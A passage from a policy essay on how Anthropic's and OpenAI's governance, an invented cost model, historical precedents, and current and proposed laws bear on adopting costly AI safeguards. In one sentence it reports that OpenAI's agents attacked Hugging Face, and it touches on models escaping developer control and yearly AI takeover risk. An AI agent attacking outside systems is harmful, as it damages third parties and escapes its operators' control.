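Anthropic wrote that it did not consider this latitude enough, so it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a single share that lets it choose and remove a majority of the directors. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it can't dismiss the chief executive directly, so it has to act through the board.

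The co-founders also have a special share. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose, so outside shareholders can't outvote its holders. The share begins to lose its power when only two co-founders or their successors remain.

The trust's majority is weaker than it looks. Ortutay reports that the trust directly elects three of the seven directors and that shareholders, with the founders in the majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but that person can't join or leave the board without the consent of a nominating committee that the founders will probably control. If the trust's three directors wanted a costly safeguard and the other three opposed it, the seventh director would decide, and the founders could have blocked any candidate they expected to side with the trust.

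Fortune (2026) reported in June that a large enough majority of investors could also end the trust's power. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no such provision in the company's pre-listing charter and presumed that it was in the trust agreement, which is not public. Zvi Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert.

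In practice, therefore, outsiders' interests at Anthropic depend mostly on what the founders want. Each founder owns about $20 billion of shares at the offer price, but they have pledged 80% of their holdings to charity. The pledge reduces what they would personally lose from a costly safeguard, but they still have reason to want a high share price, because a lower one would leave less for their charities.

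Anthropic's draft prospectus gives investors some examples of profit the company has forgone. For example, Anthropic says it decided not to build image and video generators, despite their commercial appeal, so that it could use the computing power for its research and safety priorities. This is only partly evidence of sacrifice, since research also leads to better products. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much the company is willing to give up for safety. If so, its investors have agreed to less sacrifice than its public statements suggest.

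### The terms for OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later put its commercial work into a subsidiary that capped investors' returns. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation without the cap. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI accepted conditions.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the company and the power to appoint and remove its directors. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can order precautions or stop a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

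Under these terms, owners' financial interests count for nothing in safety decisions. If OpenAI were one of the invented developers, its directors could not use the $150 million a year that the safeguard would cost shareholders as a reason to reject it. This standard is stricter than the duty to balance, and public officials as well as shareholders have a role in upholding it.

A director could still reject the safeguard for other reasons. She could argue that the money would do more for humanity if OpenAI spent it on medical research, or that the company must stay ahead of less careful rivals to fulfil its mission. She could also say that a decision about a product's speed or price isn't a safety question. Most of the nonprofit's directors sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring, and the conditions required only two of them, including the head of the safety committee,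 to be off it within a year. The terms giving safety priority were already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so they did not prevent a serious mistake.

OpenAI could also go back to the attorneys general and ask for easier terms. A critic quoted by Fortune said he would not be surprised if the company did so because the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price.

### Whether a stock listing weakens these arrangements

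Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Those who think a listing weakens the company's commitments point out that its share price now falls when it disappoints investors. Kreps told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit conflicts with profit. There is little precedent, since the public benefit corporations already listed, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller.

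The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) compares the company's stated purpose with Google's old motto, "Don't be evil". Within about eight years of Google going public, American regulators had twice accused it of violating users' privacy. Google's founders had shares with extra votes, but their control didn't prevent this. Google was not a public benefit corporation, though, and no trust chose its directors.

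On the other reading, the listing makes the company freer to spend on safety. Amodei said on the day of the listing that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure" and that the money strengthened its resolve, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The proceeds also make the company less dependent on any single investor. Gadinis expects investors' questions to reveal more about a listed company. That could help outsiders too, though investors will mostly ask about risks to their own money.

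The changes to the board give some support to both sides. Before the listing, according to loops, holders of preferred shares elected one director and the trust elected four. The founders now control the investors' former seat and two others through their 50.1% of the votes, and the trust needs the nominating committee's consent to fill its fourth seat. Investors therefore have less formal power, the trust may also have less, and the founders have more. Whether this is better or worse than the old arrangement depends on whether the founders can be trusted to put safety first.

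The founders' independence has not yet been seriously tested. Eleven days after the listing, Anthropic postponed its next large training run, but its shares rose, so the founders did not have to choose between caution and keeping shareholders happy.

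## Getting a measure adopted when it does not pay

Neither invented company would install the $300 million safeguard on its own, although the benefit to society would far exceed the cost. Researchers could make the safeguard cheaper. A government could pay for it or make developers bear more of the cost of accidents. A law or an agreement could also require both companies to install it.

The first three remedies act on the same sum. A developer that decides alone installs the safeguard if

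r × L + S > C + B

where r is the cut in the yearly chance of an accident, L is what an accident costs the developer, S is any subsidy, C is the cost of the safeguard, and B is the business the developer loses to its rival. In the example, r is one percentage point, L is $10 billion, C is $300 million and B is $60 million. Without a subsidy, the left side comes to $100 million and the right side to $360 million, which leaves a gap of $260 million a year.

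### What each remedy has to achieve

Cheaper methods would have to bring the cost below $40 million, a cut of 87%. Faster computing alone can't do this, because the team that maintains the safeguard would still cost $60 million even if the safeguard needed no extra computing and caused no delay. Someone has to pay for research into cheaper methods only once, and every developer can then use the result. When this research fails, it has typically made the safeguard much cheaper, but still too expensive for any company to pay for alone.

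Each company would need a subsidy of more than $260 million a year for as long as it used the safeguard. If both companies accepted $260 million, taxpayers would pay $520 million a year and outsiders would avoid $3.7 billion of expected harm. Each company would also be $110 million a year better off than if neither had the safeguard. The subsidy has to be this large because it covers the business a company would lose to its rival by adopting alone, and neither company loses that business once both have adopted. If a law required both to adopt, $150 million a year each would be enough to leave them no worse off. Subsidies tend to fail when a company takes the money for work it would have done anyway, or installs something that looks like the safeguard but does little.

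Liability would have to make the developer bear more than $36 billion of an accident's harm, or 18% instead of 5%. Under a negligence rule, $18 billion would be enough if the developer's loss consists entirely of compensation and courts accept the safeguard as sufficient care. Unlike a law that requires a particular safeguard, liability lets each company look for the cheapest way to prevent harm. But liability fails when the company can't pay or victims can't trace the accident to it.

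Amodei thinks developers should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not excuse them. He also thinks liability can't ensure safety without regulation. Mowshowitz agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

A rule that binds both companies costs each $150 million a year, and neither loses business to the other. The rule works only if somebody enforces it. A company that secretly left the safeguard out would save $260 million a year, so the fine must exceed $520 million if the regulator catches half the offenders, and $2.6 billion if it catches a tenth.

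An agreement between the companies would have the same effect as a rule, but companies that care only about profit would not sign it unless the safeguard cost less than $150 million. The companies would also need a way to check on each other, which is one purpose of the embedded evaluators that Amodei has proposed.

Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who jointly hold back their products may be breaking it whatever their motive. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they can slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" means that it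 saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

These suspicions apply more to some agreements than to others. If two companies agree to run the same safety test before each release, customers lose little. An agreement on how long to wait between releases looks much more like a cartel restricting supply, and the companies could profit from the delay.

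The table shows how research that lowers the safeguard's cost to $120 million would make every other remedy easier, even though no company would adopt the safeguard at that price without help.

| Remedy (invented example) | Safeguard costs $300 million | Safeguard costs $120 million |
|---|---|---|
| Further cut in cost needed | more than $260 million | more than $80 million |
| Yearly subsidy needed for each company | more than $260 million | more than $80 million |
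| Accident cost the developer must face | more than $36 billion | more than $18 billion |
| Effect on each company of a rule or agreement | loses $150 million | gains $30 million |
| Yearly saving from cheating on it | $260 million | $80 million |

### Car safety in the United States

American carmakers went through most of these stages. Ford sold its 1956 models with a safety package called Lifeguard. A safer steering wheel and stronger door latches were standard, and buyers could pay extra for seat belts and a padded dashboard. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and Ford soon stopped centring its advertising on safety. People in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell.

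The evidence for that conclusion was poor. Chevrolet had outsold Ford in most earlier years too, and accounts disagree about how many buyers chose the belts. But carmakers acted as if it were true for a decade.

Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) accused carmakers of ignoring dangers they knew about. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously that summer, and President Johnson signed it in September. The first federal standards required cars built from January 1968 to have seat belts and a steering column that gives way in a crash.

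The government's road safety agency later estimated that its standards had added about $840, in 2002 dollars, to the cost of an average 2001 car, or roughly 4% of the price. Deaths per 100 million miles of driving fell from 5.5 in 1966 to 1.1 in 2019. Better roads, better medical care and less drunk driving contributed, but the agency credits safety equipment with saving more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had cancelled out the benefit of the new equipment by taking more risks, but most later researchers have found that they offset only part of it.

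Airbags took much longer. In 1969 the government first proposed requiring restraints that protect people who don't buckle up. In April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, then Ford's president, complained to President Nixon in person about the cost of safety rules, and the administration postponed the requirement. General Motors offered airbags as an option in the mid-1970s but sold only about 10,000 cars with them. The Carter administration issued a new rule in 1977, and the Reagan administration cancelled it in 1981. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not justified the cancellation. A weaker rule in 1984 allowed automatic seat belts instead. Congress finally required airbags in 1991, but the requirement did not cover all new cars until the 1998 models.

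By then some carmakers had changed their minds. Iacocca, who had moved to Chrysler, made driver's airbags standard in its American-built cars by 1990 and advertised them. Public attitudes had shifted, and carmakers expected to need airbags or something similar anyway. The agency estimates that frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017. The airbags also killed some children and small adults until engineers made them less forceful, so the carmakers' technical doubts had some basis.

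### The phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and the cleaning of electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from skin cancer. A company that gave up CFCs would have paid the whole cost and received almost none of the benefit.

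The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, where substitutes were easy to find. DuPont, the largest producer, had been looking for substitutes for other uses but largely stopped around 1980, because customers would not pay more for a replacement while CFCs remained legal. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont supported international limits and said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

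In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. As substitutes improved, governments tightened the treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end production of these chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and a fund financed by richer countries covered their extra costs. Some electronics makers found they saved money by cleaning circuit boards without CFCs.

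The benefits were unusually large compared with the costs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that compliance would cost the country about $21 billion over the long run and bring benefits of more than $3 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It also estimated that the country would gain more than $1 trillion even if no other country acted. The United States was therefore in a much easier position than either company in the invented example, where a company that acts alone loses money.

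Members of the treaty also stopped trading in CFCs with countries that had not joined, so a country could not stay out and sell to the rest. Compliance was fairly easy to check because scientists can measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell soon afterwards. World production of ozone-destroying chemicals has fallen by about 99%, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

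Almost everything people buy has to meet safety standards that make it more expensive, so companies clearly will comply with costly rules. It is harder to find cases where society deliberately replaced a whole technology with a safer one that was slightly worse for its users. The replacement of CFCs is one of the clearest. Solar power may be another, since governments supported it for decades partly for environmental reasons, but people disagree about how much of its fall in price came from that support. The difference matters for AI because a monitoring system can be added to an existing model, as a seat belt can to a car, while a fundamentally different and safer kind of AI would have to replace what developers now sell.

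### Whether a law also needs the measure to be cheap

A measure required by law doesn't have to be profitable for companies to use it. But its cost may decide whether legislators pass the law. Seat belts, which were cheap, became compulsory less than 18 months after the 1966 Act, while airbags, which cost several hundred dollars, took almost 30 years to reach every new car. The first limits on CFCs covered the uses that were easiest to give up.

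California's attempts to regulate AI fit the same pattern. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, pay for outside audits and hold back models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He said it singled out models for their size rather than how people used them, but several large AI companies had also lobbied against it. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report incidents.

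Some laws, however, have imposed large costs from the start. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, Congress required drug companies to prove that new medicines work. The trials for a single drug now often cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In 1970, Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by 90% within about six years, which no production car could do at the time. Congress and regulators later postponed the deadlines, but most new cars had catalytic converters by 1975. In both cases, the public could see the harm, and every company had to comply.

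A law can therefore pass even if the safeguard it requires is expensive, but a low cost weakens opposition. In the invented example, neither company would install a $140 million safeguard alone, but both would have a reason to support a law that required it. Researchers who want a law thus have an easier cost target to meet than those who hope for voluntary adoption.

### The laws in force

The European Union's AI Act is the strictest law that now applies to frontier models. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand further precautions or order a developer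 to withdraw a model from the European market.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that takes in $68 billion a year, four times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, that would be about $2 billion. A fine of that size would make it unprofitable to leave out the invented safeguard if the chance of getting caught was above about 13%. It is less certain whether the Act would require the safeguard, because developers can follow a voluntary code of practice that lets them define which risks are acceptable. Much depends on how often the Commission overrules them.

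American state laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If a company's framework promised the hypothetical safeguard, the company could save $260 million a year by breaking that promise, so the fine would do little to deter it. The company could also avoid the fine by promising less in its framework. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 that is separate from its own Responsible Scaling Policy.

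The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law, and the amended act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also passed safeguards, in SB 315. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups that bill with the California and New York ones as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported.

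The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is broader but voluntary. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it in September 2026, and it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. A company that ignores it faces embarrassment but no legal penalty.

The American government has nevertheless imposed a costly measure without any AI law. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two of its most advanced models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the suspension began on 12 June and access returned on 1 July. This shows that a government can act quickly, but Anthropic had no published standard it could have met in advance to avoid the order.

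### The proposals before Congress

Congress had passed no general AI law by autumn 2026. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI. The two also introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment, incident reports and checks that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026).

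Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for an order to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one.

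The hypothetical accident would do 200 times the damage this threshold requires, but a judge might not consider a 2% yearly chance imminent. In that case, the draft would give the government no power over the developer that lacks the safeguard. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

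In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asks for much more. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he wants developers to assess the risks of advanced models before training them or using them internally, and he wants independent tests with government power to block unsafe models. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, and developers would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. If each yearly model came out 60 to 90 days later as a result, the invented developer would lose $180 million to $270 million a year. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, which the October draft would have prevented in some areas.

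A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new level of capability. The essay makes the same argument for a binding rule as the two-company example. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, the essay calls shared standards essential to keep cautious companies from falling behind. It does not say who would set the limits or how to measure them.

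Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to go further than either company. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and would pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

| Law or proposal | What it mainly requires | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing and reduction of serious risks, which can be costly | Yes |
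| California, New York and Illinois laws | Disclosure | Yes, New York's from 2027 |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside audits | No |
| Anthropic's October draft | Disclosure and testing, with a halt only for imminent catastrophe | Proposal, under revision |
| FRONTIER Act | Includes a power to halt dangerous models | Bill |
| Amodei's principles | Costly tests, delays and safety thresholds | Proposal |
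| OpenAI's principles | Limits on capability, with safeguards first | Proposal |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | A pause and a permanent ban | Bill |

The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that large Democratic gains in the midterm elections and growing public concern have made a safety law more likely. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI doubts that Anthropic will help. He agrees with much of Amodei's essay but told readers to judge the company by its lobbying, and the only federal bill it had promoted was the October draft. Amodei could answer him by backing a specific bill that contains the five principles.

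### Whom the rules would protect

Large companies can use safety rules to keep small ones out. An opinion piece in Financial Express argues that equal rules would stop safety from being a competitive disadvantage, but warns that expensive compliance could strengthen the biggest developers. Under the invented safeguard, a newcomer a tenth the size of the large developers would pay a tenth as much for computing and delay, $24 million, but would still need the same $60 million team. Relative to its size, its $84 million total would be 2.8 times what the large developers pay.

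Lawmakers can exempt small companies. The framework Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover only developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An exemption is safe only as long as small companies can't build dangerous models, and The Decoder notes that Anthropic expects the computing power needed for such models to fall.

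Strict rules may also hurt the large companies. In Tsoy's economic model, a legal minimum raises investment in safety, but a very strict one lowers profits and may slow the use of AI or drive the provider out of the market. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, so it can't show whether those effects would be bad in the cases that worry safety researchers most.

Foreign rivals are a more serious problem for a national law. If a foreign company not covered by the law took $60 million of business a year from each of the hypothetical developers, the rule would cost each of them $210 million instead of $150 million. The blogger Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September with the words "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the same proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

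A country can apply its rules to every product sold there, as the United States does with imported cars. This protects domestic companies from losing customers at home to less careful foreign ones, but it doesn't protect them abroad or slow foreign research. Amodei therefore combines his proposals with support for three bills that would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. Mowshowitz thinks America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. If both are wrong about the lead, a costly national rule would need the support of an international agreement, and AI training is harder to detect than CFCs in the air.

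### Regulators who don't catch anything

A law may also fail because nobody checks compliance well. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a system in which governments set safety targets and license private regulators to check that AI companies meet them. A regulator can either invest in good tests or save money and miss unsafe behaviour. Companies see which it has chosen, and some develop safely only if it has invested in good tests.

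If governments pay regulators a bounty for every unsafe company they catch, a good regulator earns little, because it deters companies from unsafe behaviour and so has few to catch. It then has no reason to keep paying for good tests, and once it stops, companies become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. The government then needs enough expertise to discover what regulators missed.

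In the model, regulators could also get companies to take precautions at much lower levels of risk. Suppose that skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast and that the prize for winning is large. The companies would be better off collectively if they all took precautions once skipping them carried a 33% risk of disaster, but without regulation they learn to do so only when the risk exceeds about 78%. If regulators catch half of the companies that skip precautions and stop them completely, that threshold falls to about 24%. When the risk is between 24% and 33%, the rules would slow companies down more than their joint interest justifies. But this calculation leaves out harm to everyone else, and counting it would make precautions worthwhile at a much lower risk.

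Anthropic's October draft would let developers pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. That removes the bounty problem, but an evaluator that hopes for repeat business still has a reason to be lenient. AI Futures Project researchers Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield object more fundamentally to Amodei's proposals. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so companies could carry on dangerously with an official "stamp of approval". Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the proposed waiting periods are too short to stop progress from accelerating sharply.

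Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research doubts that a law capping the yearly risk of an AI takeover would work. He expects companies to run risks of 10% or 20% a year, which would seem insane to regulators. He thinks a government that believed such figures would do something far more drastic than negotiate over the cap. If a company reported a risk below the cap, he would therefore suspect its assessment. Laws that require particular precautions are easier to check, but lawmakers have to choose the precautions in advance, and companies will lobby to weaken them.

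These are good reasons to prefer rules that outsiders can test, such as a 60-day wait. Judging by the 13% figure for the EU's maximum fine, weak enforcement still does some good if the fine is large.

### What safety researchers should work on

Safety researchers can limit themselves to techniques that companies would adopt voluntarily, or also develop costly ones that companies might adopt because of a law or a crisis. In Redwood Research's safety-usefulness model, researchers can either develop techniques that give more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or persuade developers to accept a larger loss. The model is a poor guide when the pressure comes from regulators or the public, because adoption of a technique then depends less on how much usefulness it sacrifices.

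Cheap techniques are appealing because companies can start using them soon, without waiting for Congress. Shlegeris still thinks a few people inside AI companies could prevent a meaningful share of the risk by installing them, and that researchers should notice when a technique is very inconvenient. But he has become less enthusiastic about relying on cheap techniques and now puts relatively more weight on getting companies to accept bigger sacrifices.

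Research on an expensive safeguard can be a better choice than research on a cheap one even if a law or crisis probably won't force developers to install it. Suppose a cheap technique costs each of the two developers $5 million a year, loses them no customers and cuts the yearly risk of an accident from 2% to 1.9%. It saves each developer $10 million, so both adopt it, and society gains $390 million a year after costs. The $300 million safeguard would bring society $3.4 billion a year if both developers installed it. If the two research projects cost the same and take equally long, the expensive safeguard is the better choice when the chance that a law or crisis forces both developers to install it is above about 11%.

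The answer depends on whether the law would pass anyway, whether it would come late, whether the safeguard would stop working on newer models, and whether other researchers are already developing it. Legislators can more easily require a technique that already exists, and in a crisis a company can use only what is ready. Inventors patented airbags in the early 1950s, well before anyone proposed requiring them.

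A researcher who chooses a costly technique has to show that it works in a laboratory, but regulators will also want to know what it costs at full scale and how an outsider could check that a company is using it. Companies rarely have a reason to publish either, so charities or governments may have to pay for that work.
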